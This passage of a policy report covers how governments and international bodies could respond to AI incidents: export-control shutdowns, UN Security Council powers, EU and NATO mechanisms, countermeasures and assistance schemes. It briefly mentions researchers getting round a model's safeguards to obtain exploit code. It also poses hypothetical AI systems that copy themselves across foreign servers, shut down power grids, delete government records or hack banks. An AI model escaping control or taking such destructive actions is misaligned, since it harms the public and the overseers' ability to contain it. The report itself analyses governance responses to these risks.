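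The shutdown also affected customers who used the models through other companies' cloud services, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Ongoing conversations in Fable 5 ended with an error, and software that sent it requests stopped getting answers, the Estonian site am.ee reported in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). A hospital that had built Fable into its systems would have had to switch to another model that night.

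The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way to get around Fable's safeguards. In their test, the model identified several software weaknesses and wrote code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic said less capable models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, which has published the weights of other Kimi models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence. But if Anthropic was right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could have used other models, and it took two advanced tools away from defenders.

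The restrictions lasted 18 days. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reported that on 26 June the government let what it called "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. These were American organisations. When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still working with it to extend Mythos access to more American and foreign partners. Fable returned for users worldwide on 1 July.

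### An uncertain legal basis

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The order relied partly on a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters about computer chips bound for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

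Lawyers also questioned whether using a model on Anthropic's computers counts as an export, since the model does not leave them. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the letter targeted the models themselves, whereas users receive only the models' output. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic complied at once, so the order worked without a court deciding whether it was lawful.

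Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026). One department could therefore cut off a model worldwide without formally considering the effects on hospitals, security teams or allies. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

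R Street argued that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment officials can track. This is a strong objection to controlling published weights. For a hosted model, the developer's servers are an effective chokepoint, as the events of 12 June showed, but the government could not separate foreign users from Americans, or attackers from defenders.

### What allies lost

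Allied governments had little protection from the order. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, yet the order covered British nationals too. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said the suspension had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to rely on technology it controls. He pointed to Britain's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. More chips would help Britain run its own models or published ones, but would not give it access to an American company's weights.

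The loss could be much worse in a real emergency. If attackers were using a stolen copy of a powerful model against Kenya and Britain, an order like this would leave the stolen copy running and cut off both countries' security teams from the legitimate version. Countries that rely on a foreign model for defence should therefore keep a second model ready, even if it is less capable.

The United States could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on a list of allied incident response teams that would keep their access during a suspension. Anthropic could verify a few hundred organisations much more easily than it could check the nationality of every user in one evening. The government might still want to suspend everyone if the model itself were out of control. But if it feared misuse, as it did in June, an exemption for known defenders would add little risk.

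### A buyer's right to switch off

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants countries that buy AI services to have the right to end them at once. At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which she hosted with Guterres on 23 November 2026, she said this right should be a condition of purchase, Berliner Zeitung reported. She also argued that an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados.

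A buyer can usually cancel a service, but cancellation may take weeks, and a ministry that bought the service through a local reseller may have no contract with the developer. A useful contract clause would require the supplier to stop the system within a fixed time, at any hour, and would bind every company in the supply chain. The government should also be able to demand a copy of the system's records so its investigators can find out what went wrong.

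The right would work best when the government itself has bought the system that causes the harm. If an AI assistant in Barbados's tax office began deleting records, officials could stop it without first proving who was at fault. They would still need another system, or staff who could do the work by hand, until the assistant was safe to use again.

It would help much less in Mottley's bank example. The agent might belong to a criminal or to a company that has never sold anything in Barbados, and then the government would have no contract to invoke. Even if the same developer supplied both the tax office and the attacker, switching off the tax office's assistant would not stop the attack. The government would also need the developer to promise to suspend any customer whose agents were attacking Barbados.

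Barbados also has little bargaining power. A developer with hundreds of millions of users might rather lose such a small customer than rewrite its contracts. Caribbean governments would have a better chance of getting the clause if they bought together, or if a large buyer such as the EU made it standard. Even then, a contract could not keep a service running against the wishes of the developer's home government, so Barbados would have lost access to Fable 5 in June whatever its contract said.

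### Deciding who is in charge

Officials can lose hours deciding which agency should order a shutdown or ask another country for one. The pilot study of AI crisis planning by Mengesha and colleagues offers a way to settle this beforehand. The team wrote just under 30 scenarios across four types of crisis, and varied three features within each type to avoid preparing for only one kind of event. The cyber scenarios, for instance, differed in whether someone intended the harm, whether few or many people had the dangerous ability, and whether the AI system acted without human approval.

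The researchers defined each government capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed system. They first asked whether a scenario called for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. Then they rated how much it would help and how much it would harm others. The harm rating is important for shutdowns, because cutting off a cloud service might stop an attack but also disable a hospital.

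The study found that governments would have to prepare 12 of the 13 rated capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but only 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Four capabilities, for containing computing power, models, deployed systems and infrastructure, were needed only in the scenarios that threatened human survival. Governments are therefore least likely to use these four in ordinary emergencies, and could easily neglect them.

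Mengesha and colleagues advise each government to name a lead institution for every type of crisis, and if possible a particular office within it. They also recommend checking which developers, suppliers and foreign regulators that institution could call on. Both steps require few resources, and governments can take them without predicting which crisis will come first.

The study does not say which institutions should lead. An incident response team is the natural choice for a cyberattack, and a health ministry for an epidemic. For loss of control, the lead could be an AI safety institute, paired with a regulator that can legally order a shutdown. Concentration of power is the hardest case because the government may be responsible. The lead should then be a body that ministers cannot easily dismiss, such as a court or a parliamentary committee.

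The pilot was small and had other limitations. The researchers assigned the ratings themselves rather than asking a panel of outside experts, and they often had to guess because no government has faced these situations. They gave every scenario equal weight, so a different selection of scenarios would change the percentages. They also assumed a generally competent government and left differences between countries for later work. Those differences matter most for Kenya, since the team notes that cutting off computing power is easier in the country where the computers are. A lead agency in Nairobi would know whom to call, but the Netherlands would still have the power to switch off the servers.

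## Deciding on collective action: which bodies have the power

When a host government refuses to help, or copies of a harmful AI system are running in many countries, the affected state needs other governments to act with it. The UN Security Council is the only body that can order every UN member to take part. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of the Council ordering anything in response to an AI incident. The EU, NATO and the G7 can act without the Council, but any direct authority they have covers only their own members.

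### How a matter reaches the Security Council

Suppose an AI system has copied itself onto rented servers in a dozen countries and is shutting down power grids in East Africa. Kenya asks the host governments to disconnect the servers, and two refuse. Kenya could take the matter to the UN Security Council even without a seat there, because Article 35 of the UN Charter lets any UN member bring such a situation to the Council's attention. It could write that day to the Council's president, a post that rotates monthly among the members, and the president would call a meeting.

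A Council member that wants to prevent the discussion can demand a vote on the agenda. The discussion goes ahead if nine of the fifteen members vote for it, and no permanent member can veto it, because the vote is procedural. In January 2022, Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops near Ukraine and lost by ten votes to two. Members can also raise an incident in closed consultations, as Estonia, the United Kingdom and the United States did in March 2020 when they accused Russia of cyberattacks on Georgia. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), a study by the independent organisation Security Council Report, recommends fuller use of such methods for serious technological incidents when formal discussion is difficult.

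The Council would probably let Kenya speak at the meeting, but Kenya could not vote. Under Article 34, the Council could investigate whether the situation was likely to endanger international peace. A permanent member could veto that investigation but could not stop the meeting.

### Finding a threat to the peace

Before it imposes sanctions or authorises force, the Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression under Article 39. An AI incident would most likely count as a threat, since breaches and aggression normally involve armed force between states. As Security Council Report explains, the Charter's rules depend on the effects of an event rather than the technology behind it, and Article 39 findings are mainly political judgments. Article 39 sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

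In 2014 the Council made such a finding about a danger that had no attacker, when it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. Its 2020 resolution on COVID-19 described the pandemic only as "likely to endanger" peace, a phrase from the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement, which does not provide for sanctions or force. The Ebola case helps Kenya because it suggests that the Council can recognise a threat before anyone knows who caused the blackouts.

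According to Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University, the meaning of Article 39 for AI remains underdeveloped. It argues that states designed the Council to deal with identifiable actors whose conduct others could attribute to them. Uncertainty about the culprit makes it hard to punish anyone, but does not prevent a finding that a threat exists. Governments have yet to settle several other questions:

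- Can an AI system be a threat before it has caused harm? In resolution 1540, the Council treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat without waiting for a particular attack. It could reason similarly about a stolen model that helps people make pathogens, but it has never said that model weights are comparable to weapons.
- Is an accident at a private company enough? The Council regularly acts against armed groups, which intend to do harm. A developer that loses control of an agent may have been trying to prevent exactly that.
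- Does slow, scattered harm count? A chatbot that worsens its users' mental health in many countries would be difficult to present as a threat to peace between states.

A European diplomat told Reuters in September 2026 that the risks of losing control of AI "fall squarely within the Security Council's mandate", according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. The diplomat mainly feared that interacting algorithms might start a war. That risk fits the mandate most easily, since preventing war is the Council's central task. A blackout that every government recognised as an accident would be harder to fit under Article 39 of the UN Charter, however many people it killed.

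### What the Council could order

Article 41 of the UN Charter covers measures short of force. Its examples include cutting "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". Security Council Report notes that lawyers have cited this phrase as support for measures against digital networks. The list is not exhaustive, so the Council could also choose measures that the Charter's drafters did not foresee. Under Article 25, UN members must carry out the Council's decisions.

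What it could usefully order would depend on who controls the system:

- **A state that hosts the servers.** The Council could order it to disconnect them, preserve their contents and admit investigators. If it refused, other states could have to restrict trade with it or stop selling it computer chips.
- **A company.** Council resolutions normally bind governments, which must then make companies obey through national law. The Council could tell every government to stop its cloud operators from running a named model. It could also freeze a developer's assets, but this might take AI services away from hospitals around the world, so an order against one model would usually be better.
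- **A criminal or terrorist group.** The Council could freeze the group's money, ban its leaders from travelling and forbid anyone to sell it computing power. It already maintains a sanctions list of people and groups linked to al-Qaida and Islamic State.
- **A system that nobody controls.** Sanctions would be pointless because there is no one to put under pressure. The only useful orders would go to governments with authority over the computers and networks.

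The Council could also set general rules, as it did for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in resolution 1540. It could require every state to make AI companies report serious incidents and to warn any country whose systems an agent has entered. Such a rule would have given Australia a legal claim to prompt notice of the Medicare breach. But many governments would object to the Council's fifteen members making law for all 193 UN member states, as they did with resolution 1540.

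Courts can also block sanctions on companies and individuals. In 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the UN Security Council's al-Qaida list, because he had no proper chance to contest the accusations. An AI developer on a similar list would have excellent lawyers to contest its listing. The Security Council should therefore publish as much evidence as it safely can and let the company challenge the decision.

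If measures under Article 41 are inadequate, Article 42 allows the Council to use force "by air, sea, or land forces". Security Council Report notes that those words, read strictly, might exclude cyber operations, but that some lawyers read them more broadly because of the article's purpose. The Council has no forces of its own, so it would have to authorise willing states to act. Bombing a data centre could kill staff and leave other copies of the system running. An authorised cyber operation would be more useful and would remove the legal risk Kenya would face in disabling foreign servers on its own.

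### The veto

A binding Security Council resolution needs nine votes, and any of the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it by voting against it. Abstaining does not block it. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto measures against a developer from its own country.

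A permanent member's decision to use its veto can depend on what the resolution demands. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, Russia voted for a resolution that demanded access to the crash site and cooperation with investigators. A year later, it vetoed a resolution to create a tribunal to prosecute those responsible.

Kenya would be wise to start with a similarly modest request, such as asking the Council to order governments to disconnect the servers and preserve the records, and to leave the question of blame for later. The developer's home government might accept this after an accident, especially if the system also threatened its own grid. It would be much less willing if its intelligence agencies used the system.

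### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, under the British presidency, and the United States convened the next one in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another debate in September 2025. Security Council Report counted 23 meetings on technology between 2016 and 2025, of which nearly two-thirds used the "Arria formula", an informal format in which the Council takes no decisions. The choice of format partly reflects how sensitive the subject is among the members.

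The whole Council has agreed on one general text, a presidential statement of 21 October 2024 on science, technology and innovation. Switzerland drafted the statement, which is listed in Security Council Report's *UN Documents for Technologies*. Presidential statements require the agreement of all fifteen members but impose no sanctions or other measures. The members agreed to pay more systematic attention to scientific developments that affect peace and security, but attempts to follow up with analytical reports by the Secretary-General failed.

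A statement of 31 December 2025 dealt more directly with AI, but only Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued it. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, says the four recalled the Council's responsibility for peace but took no position on how to govern AI. The center attributes the careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in AI governance.

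### The September briefing

On 23 September 2026, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A speaker at the 2025 debate had already warned about loss of human control, as UN Press recorded. France argued that the Council should deal with AI because the technology makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain.

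Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the members that none of them could contain the threat alone, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported the guests' practical requests. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for quick reporting and secure channels between governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

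The Council could order states to impose most of these duties, but three permanent members disagree about its role:

- **The United States** opposes global regulation. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation reported. He wanted the Council to concentrate on sharing good practice, so that countries could build their own capacity.
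- **China** wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). But support for the UN in general does not commit China to action by the Security Council in particular.
- **Russia** said that states should decide nationally how to keep AI under human control, and that international dialogue should take place between governments and rest on consensus. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, reported these remarks for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In 2025, Russia had also questioned how AI as a general theme relates to the Council's mandate.

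Kratsios was objecting to permanent rules for AI, so his speech is not evidence that the United States would veto an emergency order to disconnect a dangerous system. China's position suggests it could support such an order, provided China did not see it as a precedent for restricting Chinese companies. Of the three positions, Russia's insistence on consensus is the least promising for quick action.

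### The November debate and the new expert group

Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, chaired an open debate on 24 November, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam ready to join UN member states in responsible use* (2026). Its subject was conflict resolution in an age of rapid technological change, so speakers discussed drones, peacekeeping and disinformation as well as AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over technology from destabilising international peace. But he looked mainly to the General Assembly's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance for common safety rules.

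Fu again asked for the UN to have the leading role and warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to Elbalad News' *الصين*. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said the UN Charter and the other foundations of international security remained as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. His statement is compatible with the Council using its existing powers in an AI emergency, but does not indicate that Russia wants the Council to prepare for one.

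An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security met for the first time six days before the debate, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Security Council Report had recommended such a group in March. The group could give members better technical advice and a regular place to discuss incidents, which the Council has lacked. The Center on International Cooperation judged that the permanent members were not ready to agree on a formal subsidiary body, so an informal group was probably as much as supporters could get.

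The Council has discussed AI but appears to have adopted no resolution devoted to it, and no sanctions, reporting duty or other binding measure aimed specifically at it. It could still use its ordinary powers, but members would have to work out how to apply them to AI during the emergency.

### Ways round a blocked Council

Article 99 lets the Secretary-General bring to the Council's attention any matter he thinks may threaten international peace. This would help if the victim did not understand what was happening, or was afraid to accuse a powerful country. But it cannot make the Council's members agree. Guterres invoked it over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and the United States vetoed a ceasefire resolution two days later. He has called runaway AI an existential threat, but there is no public record of him invoking the article over an AI incident. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor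 will have to decide when an AI incident is serious enough to invoke it.

If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under its "Uniting for Peace" resolution of 1950. Nine Council members, or a majority of all UN members, can call an emergency special session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so the veto does not apply. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Council called such a session, and the Assembly demanded by 141 votes to five that Russia withdraw. Russia ignored the demand, which was not legally binding.

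The Assembly can recommend that states disconnect servers, impose sanctions or help the victim. It can also open an investigation. In December 2016, while the Council was deadlocked over Syria, the Assembly set up a body, without the Syrian government's consent, to collect evidence of serious crimes there. It could create a similar body to preserve the records of an AI incident, but companies could refuse to hand over those records unless their own governments compelled them.

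Kenya would also need the support of two-thirds of the members voting for or against, because the Assembly requires that majority for recommendations on peace and security. A recent Russian resolution suggests how hard this could be on AI. It called for developing countries to have more access to AI and opposed monopolies. The Assembly's Second Committee approved it in November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). That was 58% of the votes cast, enough in committee but short of two-thirds. Governments might unite more easily behind a country whose hospitals had lost power than behind a Russian resolution on technology and development.

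In 2021, Guterres proposed another route, an emergency platform. His 2023 policy brief described it as a set of procedures agreed beforehand, not a permanent institution. During a "complex global shock", the Secretary-General would use them to bring together governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and other groups for a limited period. His examples of such shocks included major disruption in cyberspace. The platform could have suited an AI emergency, since it would have put the developer in the same meeting as the governments and agencies dealing with the damage.

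Some governments feared that the platform would give the Secretary-General too much freedom or duplicate existing bodies. The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, kept the aim of responding better to complex global shocks but dropped the platform. Under Action 54, the Secretary-General is to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. He can still invite everyone to a meeting, but the Pact gives him no new power to activate a response or make anyone attend.

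The Pact also describes a complex global shock as one that severely affects a significant proportion of countries and of the world's population. A failure that disrupted hospitals on four continents could qualify, but blackouts in Kenya and two neighbouring countries probably would not.

### The European Union

The EU can coordinate a response through its Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The member state that holds the rotating presidency of the EU's Council of ministers can activate it without a formal vote, either on its own initiative or at another member's request. The presidency then brings together the affected governments, EU institutions and outside experts to share reports and prepare options, but the arrangement gives nobody the power to order a shutdown. Governments used the IPCR during the COVID-19 pandemic and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

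If an AI-caused disaster overwhelmed Spain, the Spanish government could invoke the solidarity clause in Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The clause covers terrorist attacks and natural or man-made disasters, so Spain would not have to establish whether the system had malfunctioned or someone had misused it. The EU would have to mobilise the instruments at its disposal, and the other members would have to assist, although each could choose how. No member has invoked the clause, and countries outside the EU, such as Kenya, cannot use it.

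Kenya might benefit more from the EU's sanctions for cyberattacks, which can also apply to serious attacks on countries outside the EU. The EU first used them in July 2020, against six people and three organisations linked to attacks such as WannaCry. The EU can freeze a hacker's assets without formally accusing a state. But all 27 governments must agree to sanction each person or organisation, and the sanctions fit deliberate attacks much better than accidents.

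The European Commission's power to restrict a general-purpose model on the EU market could have a greater immediate effect, since the Commission can use it without a unanimous vote of national governments. A developer might repair a dangerous model worldwide rather than lose its European customers.

### NATO, the G7 and financial authorities

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, any of NATO's 32 members can ask for consultations if it believes its security is threatened. It does not have to identify an attacker. Poland used Article 4 in September 2025 after Russian drones entered its airspace. During an AI emergency, allies could compare intelligence and offer technical help, but the consultations would not oblige them to do more.

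Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all. NATO leaders have said since 2014 that a serious enough cyberattack could trigger it, and since 2021 that a series of smaller ones could together do so. Decisions require consensus, and each ally chooses what help to give. NATO has invoked Article 5 only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Article 5 would be a poor basis for responding to an accident. If an American company's AI agent shut down the Polish grid, NATO would need the agreement of the United States to act, even though the United States would be a suspect.

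The G7 brings together Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. It has no treaty, voting rules or legal powers, but its leaders can coordinate what their own governments do. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, for example, G7 authorities jointly sold yen to halt a sharp rise in the currency. In an AI emergency, G7 governments could ask their developers and cloud companies to suspend the same attacker at once. But China's absence would leave a large gap if copies of the attacker were running on Chinese servers.

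Market shocks need different institutions. If AI trading agents react to one another's orders and prices collapse on several exchanges, the Financial Stability Board can help its members share information and can recommend a common response. The G20 created the board in 2009, and it brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It decides by consensus and has no legal power over markets.

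Stock exchanges and national regulators would have to stop the trading. Many exchanges pause automatically when prices fall too far. Central banks can lend to healthy banks to keep them running. During the American "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged and largely recovered in a little over half an hour, which was too fast for an international meeting to stop it. The Board would be more useful afterwards, when regulators needed to know whether the same trading agents were active in other countries.

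### Countermeasures

States can also respond individually with unfriendly steps that break no legal obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. Kenya could expel diplomats, end voluntary cooperation or stop buying a developer's services without proving that anyone had broken international law.

Countermeasures go further because the state that takes them suspends one of its own obligations. For instance, Kenya might stop granting the host state benefits that it had promised under a trade treaty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility set strict conditions:

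- The target must be a state that has committed an internationally wrongful act. An accident at a private company is not enough by itself.
- Kenya must normally ask the state to comply, announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can take urgent steps first if it needs them to protect its rights.
- The response must be proportionate. In 1997, the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far when it diverted most of the Danube's water after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.
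- Countermeasures may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. Kenya could not retaliate by cutting power to the other country's hospitals.
- They must be reversible as far as possible, and end once the state complies.

Proving a wrongful act could take Kenya months, and the host might deny that it had any duty of due diligence in cyberspace. Kenya also has few treaty benefits whose withdrawal would hurt a large economy. Some governments therefore want other states to be able to take countermeasures on a victim's behalf.

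Kersti Kaljulaid, then Estonia's president, argued in 2019 that uninjured countries should be able to support the victim of a cyber operation by taking countermeasures. France rejected the idea the same year. Canada said in 2022 that it had not seen enough state practice to conclude that the law permits such countermeasures. The International Law Commission had left the question open in 2001. In its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, the ICJ held that the United States could not take countermeasures involving force on behalf of Nicaragua's neighbours. Opponents cite this ruling as support for a wider ban on countermeasures by uninjured countries.

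Supporters can fairly say that the present rule favours powerful states, since a small country may have a legal right to respond but no means of doing so. Opponents worry that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers and escalate disputes on weak evidence. AI increases that danger because an accident can look like an attack. Until governments agree on how to establish the facts, Kenya's allies would do better to offer technical help and use retorsion, which does not depend on this unsettled area of law.

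### The options compared

Kenya could use several of these routes at once, for example by writing to the Security Council while asking the EU to press the developer.

| Body | Trigger | Voting rule | Powers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | A threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression | Nine of fifteen votes, with no veto | Binding orders, sanctions and authorisation of force | The US or China can protect its own developers |
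| UN Secretary-General | A matter that he believes may threaten peace | None; he decides | Can put the matter before the Council and convene governments | Cannot make states act |
| UN General Assembly, under Uniting for Peace | A veto blocks the Council | Two-thirds of votes for or against | Can recommend measures and create investigations | States can ignore its recommendations |
| EU crisis response (IPCR) | A major crisis that needs political coordination | No formal vote; the presidency activates it | Shared information and joint planning | Cannot order a shutdown |
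| EU solidarity clause | A disaster or terrorist attack overwhelms a member state | The affected state invokes it | Assistance from the EU and its members | Protects only EU members, and nobody has tested it |
| EU cyber sanctions | A serious cyberattack | Unanimity | Asset freezes and travel bans | Poorly suited to accidents |
| NATO | A threat to a member's security, or an armed attack for Article 5 | Any member can request consultations; joint decisions need consensus | Consultation, technical help and collective defence | Designed for hostile states and groups |
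| G7 | Its members decide to act | Consensus | Coordinates national measures and pressure on companies | Has no legal powers, and excludes China |
| Financial Stability Board | A threat to the financial system | Consensus | Information sharing and recommendations | Cannot halt trading or lend money |
| An injured state, through countermeasures | Another state's wrongful act | None; the state decides | Can suspend its own obligations towards that state | Needs evidence of state responsibility, and enough economic weight |

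## Helping affected countries and paying for the damage

After an AI-enabled disaster, a country may need engineers, doctors or money within days, and may then spend years trying to recover its losses. Governments have working schemes for sending help after nuclear accidents, chemical attacks and epidemics. Only EU members and a few EU partners can call on a comparable scheme when a power grid or payment system stops working. No treaty deals specifically with compensation for harm that an AI system causes.

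### The nuclear model

States adopted the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* in September 1986, on the same day as the convention on early warning. The assistance convention covers most of the questions that governments would otherwise have to negotiate during an emergency.

A government can ask any other member for help after a nuclear accident, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident happened in another country. It must describe the help it needs or, if it cannot, work this out with the government it asked. A similar rule for AI incidents would help a country whose central bank knew only that payments had stopped.

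A government that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse. Members also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. These offers are the basis of a network called RANET (IAEA, *International assistance*). It had 43 countries by March 2024 (ThePrint, *UAE joins International Atomic Energy Agency Response and Assistance Network*), and the IAEA (2023) reported that Ukraine had received vital equipment through it.

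The country that asked for help directs the operation on its own territory, while the assisting team's leader supervises its staff and equipment. Both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the assistance. A version for AI incidents would need an especially strict confidentiality rule, because the engineers who repair a country's computers might work for an agency that also spies on it.

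After a nuclear accident, those who provide help can do so free or ask for reimbursement. In deciding whether to charge, they must consider where the accident began, the needs of developing countries and the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities. Governments could adopt a similar rule for AI incidents, with the same consideration for countries that have no frontier AI developers.

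The host country must normally give helpers immunity from arrest and lawsuits for what they do on duty. If a foreign engineer accidentally wiped a day of bank transfers, the host could not sue her or her government, and it would have to deal with claims from account holders. It would also owe compensation if she were injured or killed. The rules on claims do not apply to wilful misconduct, and a country can reject them when it joins the treaty. These rules strongly favour the helpers, but without them few governments would let their staff work on another country's central bank's systems.

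### Chemical and biological attacks

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure with firm deadlines. Under Article X, a member can ask the OPCW for help if someone has used chemical weapons against it, or if another state's activities threaten it with them. The OPCW's director-general must forward the request within 12 hours to members that have volunteered emergency help, open an investigation within 24 hours, and normally finish it within 72. The OPCW's Executive Council then decides by simple majority whether to send more help. If there are clearly victims who need immediate help, the director-general can provide it without waiting for that vote.

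Every member must also prepare to contribute, by paying into a voluntary fund, signing an agreement with the OPCW or declaring what it could provide.

Under Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention, members also promise to help a member in danger, but only if the UN Security Council decides that a violation of the convention caused the danger. Any permanent member could veto that decision. If the attacker were one person using a chatbot, lawyers could also dispute whether anyone had violated the convention, because only states belong to it. A government that had failed to stop the attacker might have violated it, but proving that could take months.

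No country has ever invoked Article VII, which has no working procedure because its negotiators created no organisation to run one. The article sets no deadlines and does not say what a request should contain or who would coordinate the offers. France and India have proposed a database to match requests with offers, and South Africa has drafted guidelines for requests, but members decide by consensus and appear to have put neither into practice. They have agreed that they may help voluntarily while the Council deliberates.

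### Epidemics and cyberattacks

A country with an AI-enabled outbreak would do better to go to the WHO, which can help without establishing whether anyone caused it. The WHO checks emergency medical teams against common standards before a disaster, so a health ministry knows whether it is getting an outpatient clinic or a field hospital with an operating theatre. The affected government has to request or accept the teams. The WHO can also call on a global network of epidemiologists and laboratories, and release up to $500,000 from its emergency fund within 24 hours. It has had less money for this work since the United States, formerly its largest government donor, left in January 2026.

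For cyberattacks, the nearest equivalent is the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private security companies that can help when a country can't handle an attack alone, according to The Record's *EU grants Ukraine access to cybersecurity reserve for major attacks*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million from the EU budget (European Commission, *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve*, 2025). Most of the money is for help after an incident, although ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* explains that unused services can go towards preparation instead.

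Few countries outside the EU can use the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. ENISA's *Is any non-EU country eligible to receive support* explains that a country must belong to the EU's Digital Europe funding programme under an agreement that includes access to the reserve. The European Commission's *EU provides cyber support to Ukraine against major attacks* (2026) announced that Moldova was the first to qualify and that Ukraine followed in June 2026.

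ENISA assesses requests for support from EU member states itself but sends requests from non-EU countries to the Commission, according to GIT Sicherheit (2025). EU rules require a non-EU country to have prepared adequately for large incidents, and the support must fit the EU's wider policy towards that country. These conditions protect a small budget, but they exclude the least prepared countries.

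Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reserve works. ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not disclose details of the services or their users (*European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*).

### What the schemes would cover

| Scheme | Outbreak from an engineered pathogen | Power grid failure | Banking outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear assistance convention | No | Only if it leads to a nuclear or radiological emergency | No |
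| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X | No, although it covers poisons such as ricin | No | No |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article VII | Yes, if the Security Council finds a violation | No | No |
| WHO emergency teams | Yes | Medical care only | No |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | No | Yes, for eligible countries, if a cyber incident caused it | Yes, on the same condition |

International aid covers disease outbreaks better than power grid failures or banking outages. If a grid failed in Kenya, general disaster relief could bring generators, drinking water and food, but no international scheme would be obliged to send engineers to clean the grid's control systems. A banking outage would get even less help. It may injure nobody and leave no visible damage, so ordinary relief agencies would have little to do.

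The table also leaves out the case of an AI system that is copying itself across many networks but has not yet caused damage. Governments would want help most urgently at that point, but of these schemes only the EU reserve would provide it, and only to a few countries.

### A small state loses its payment system

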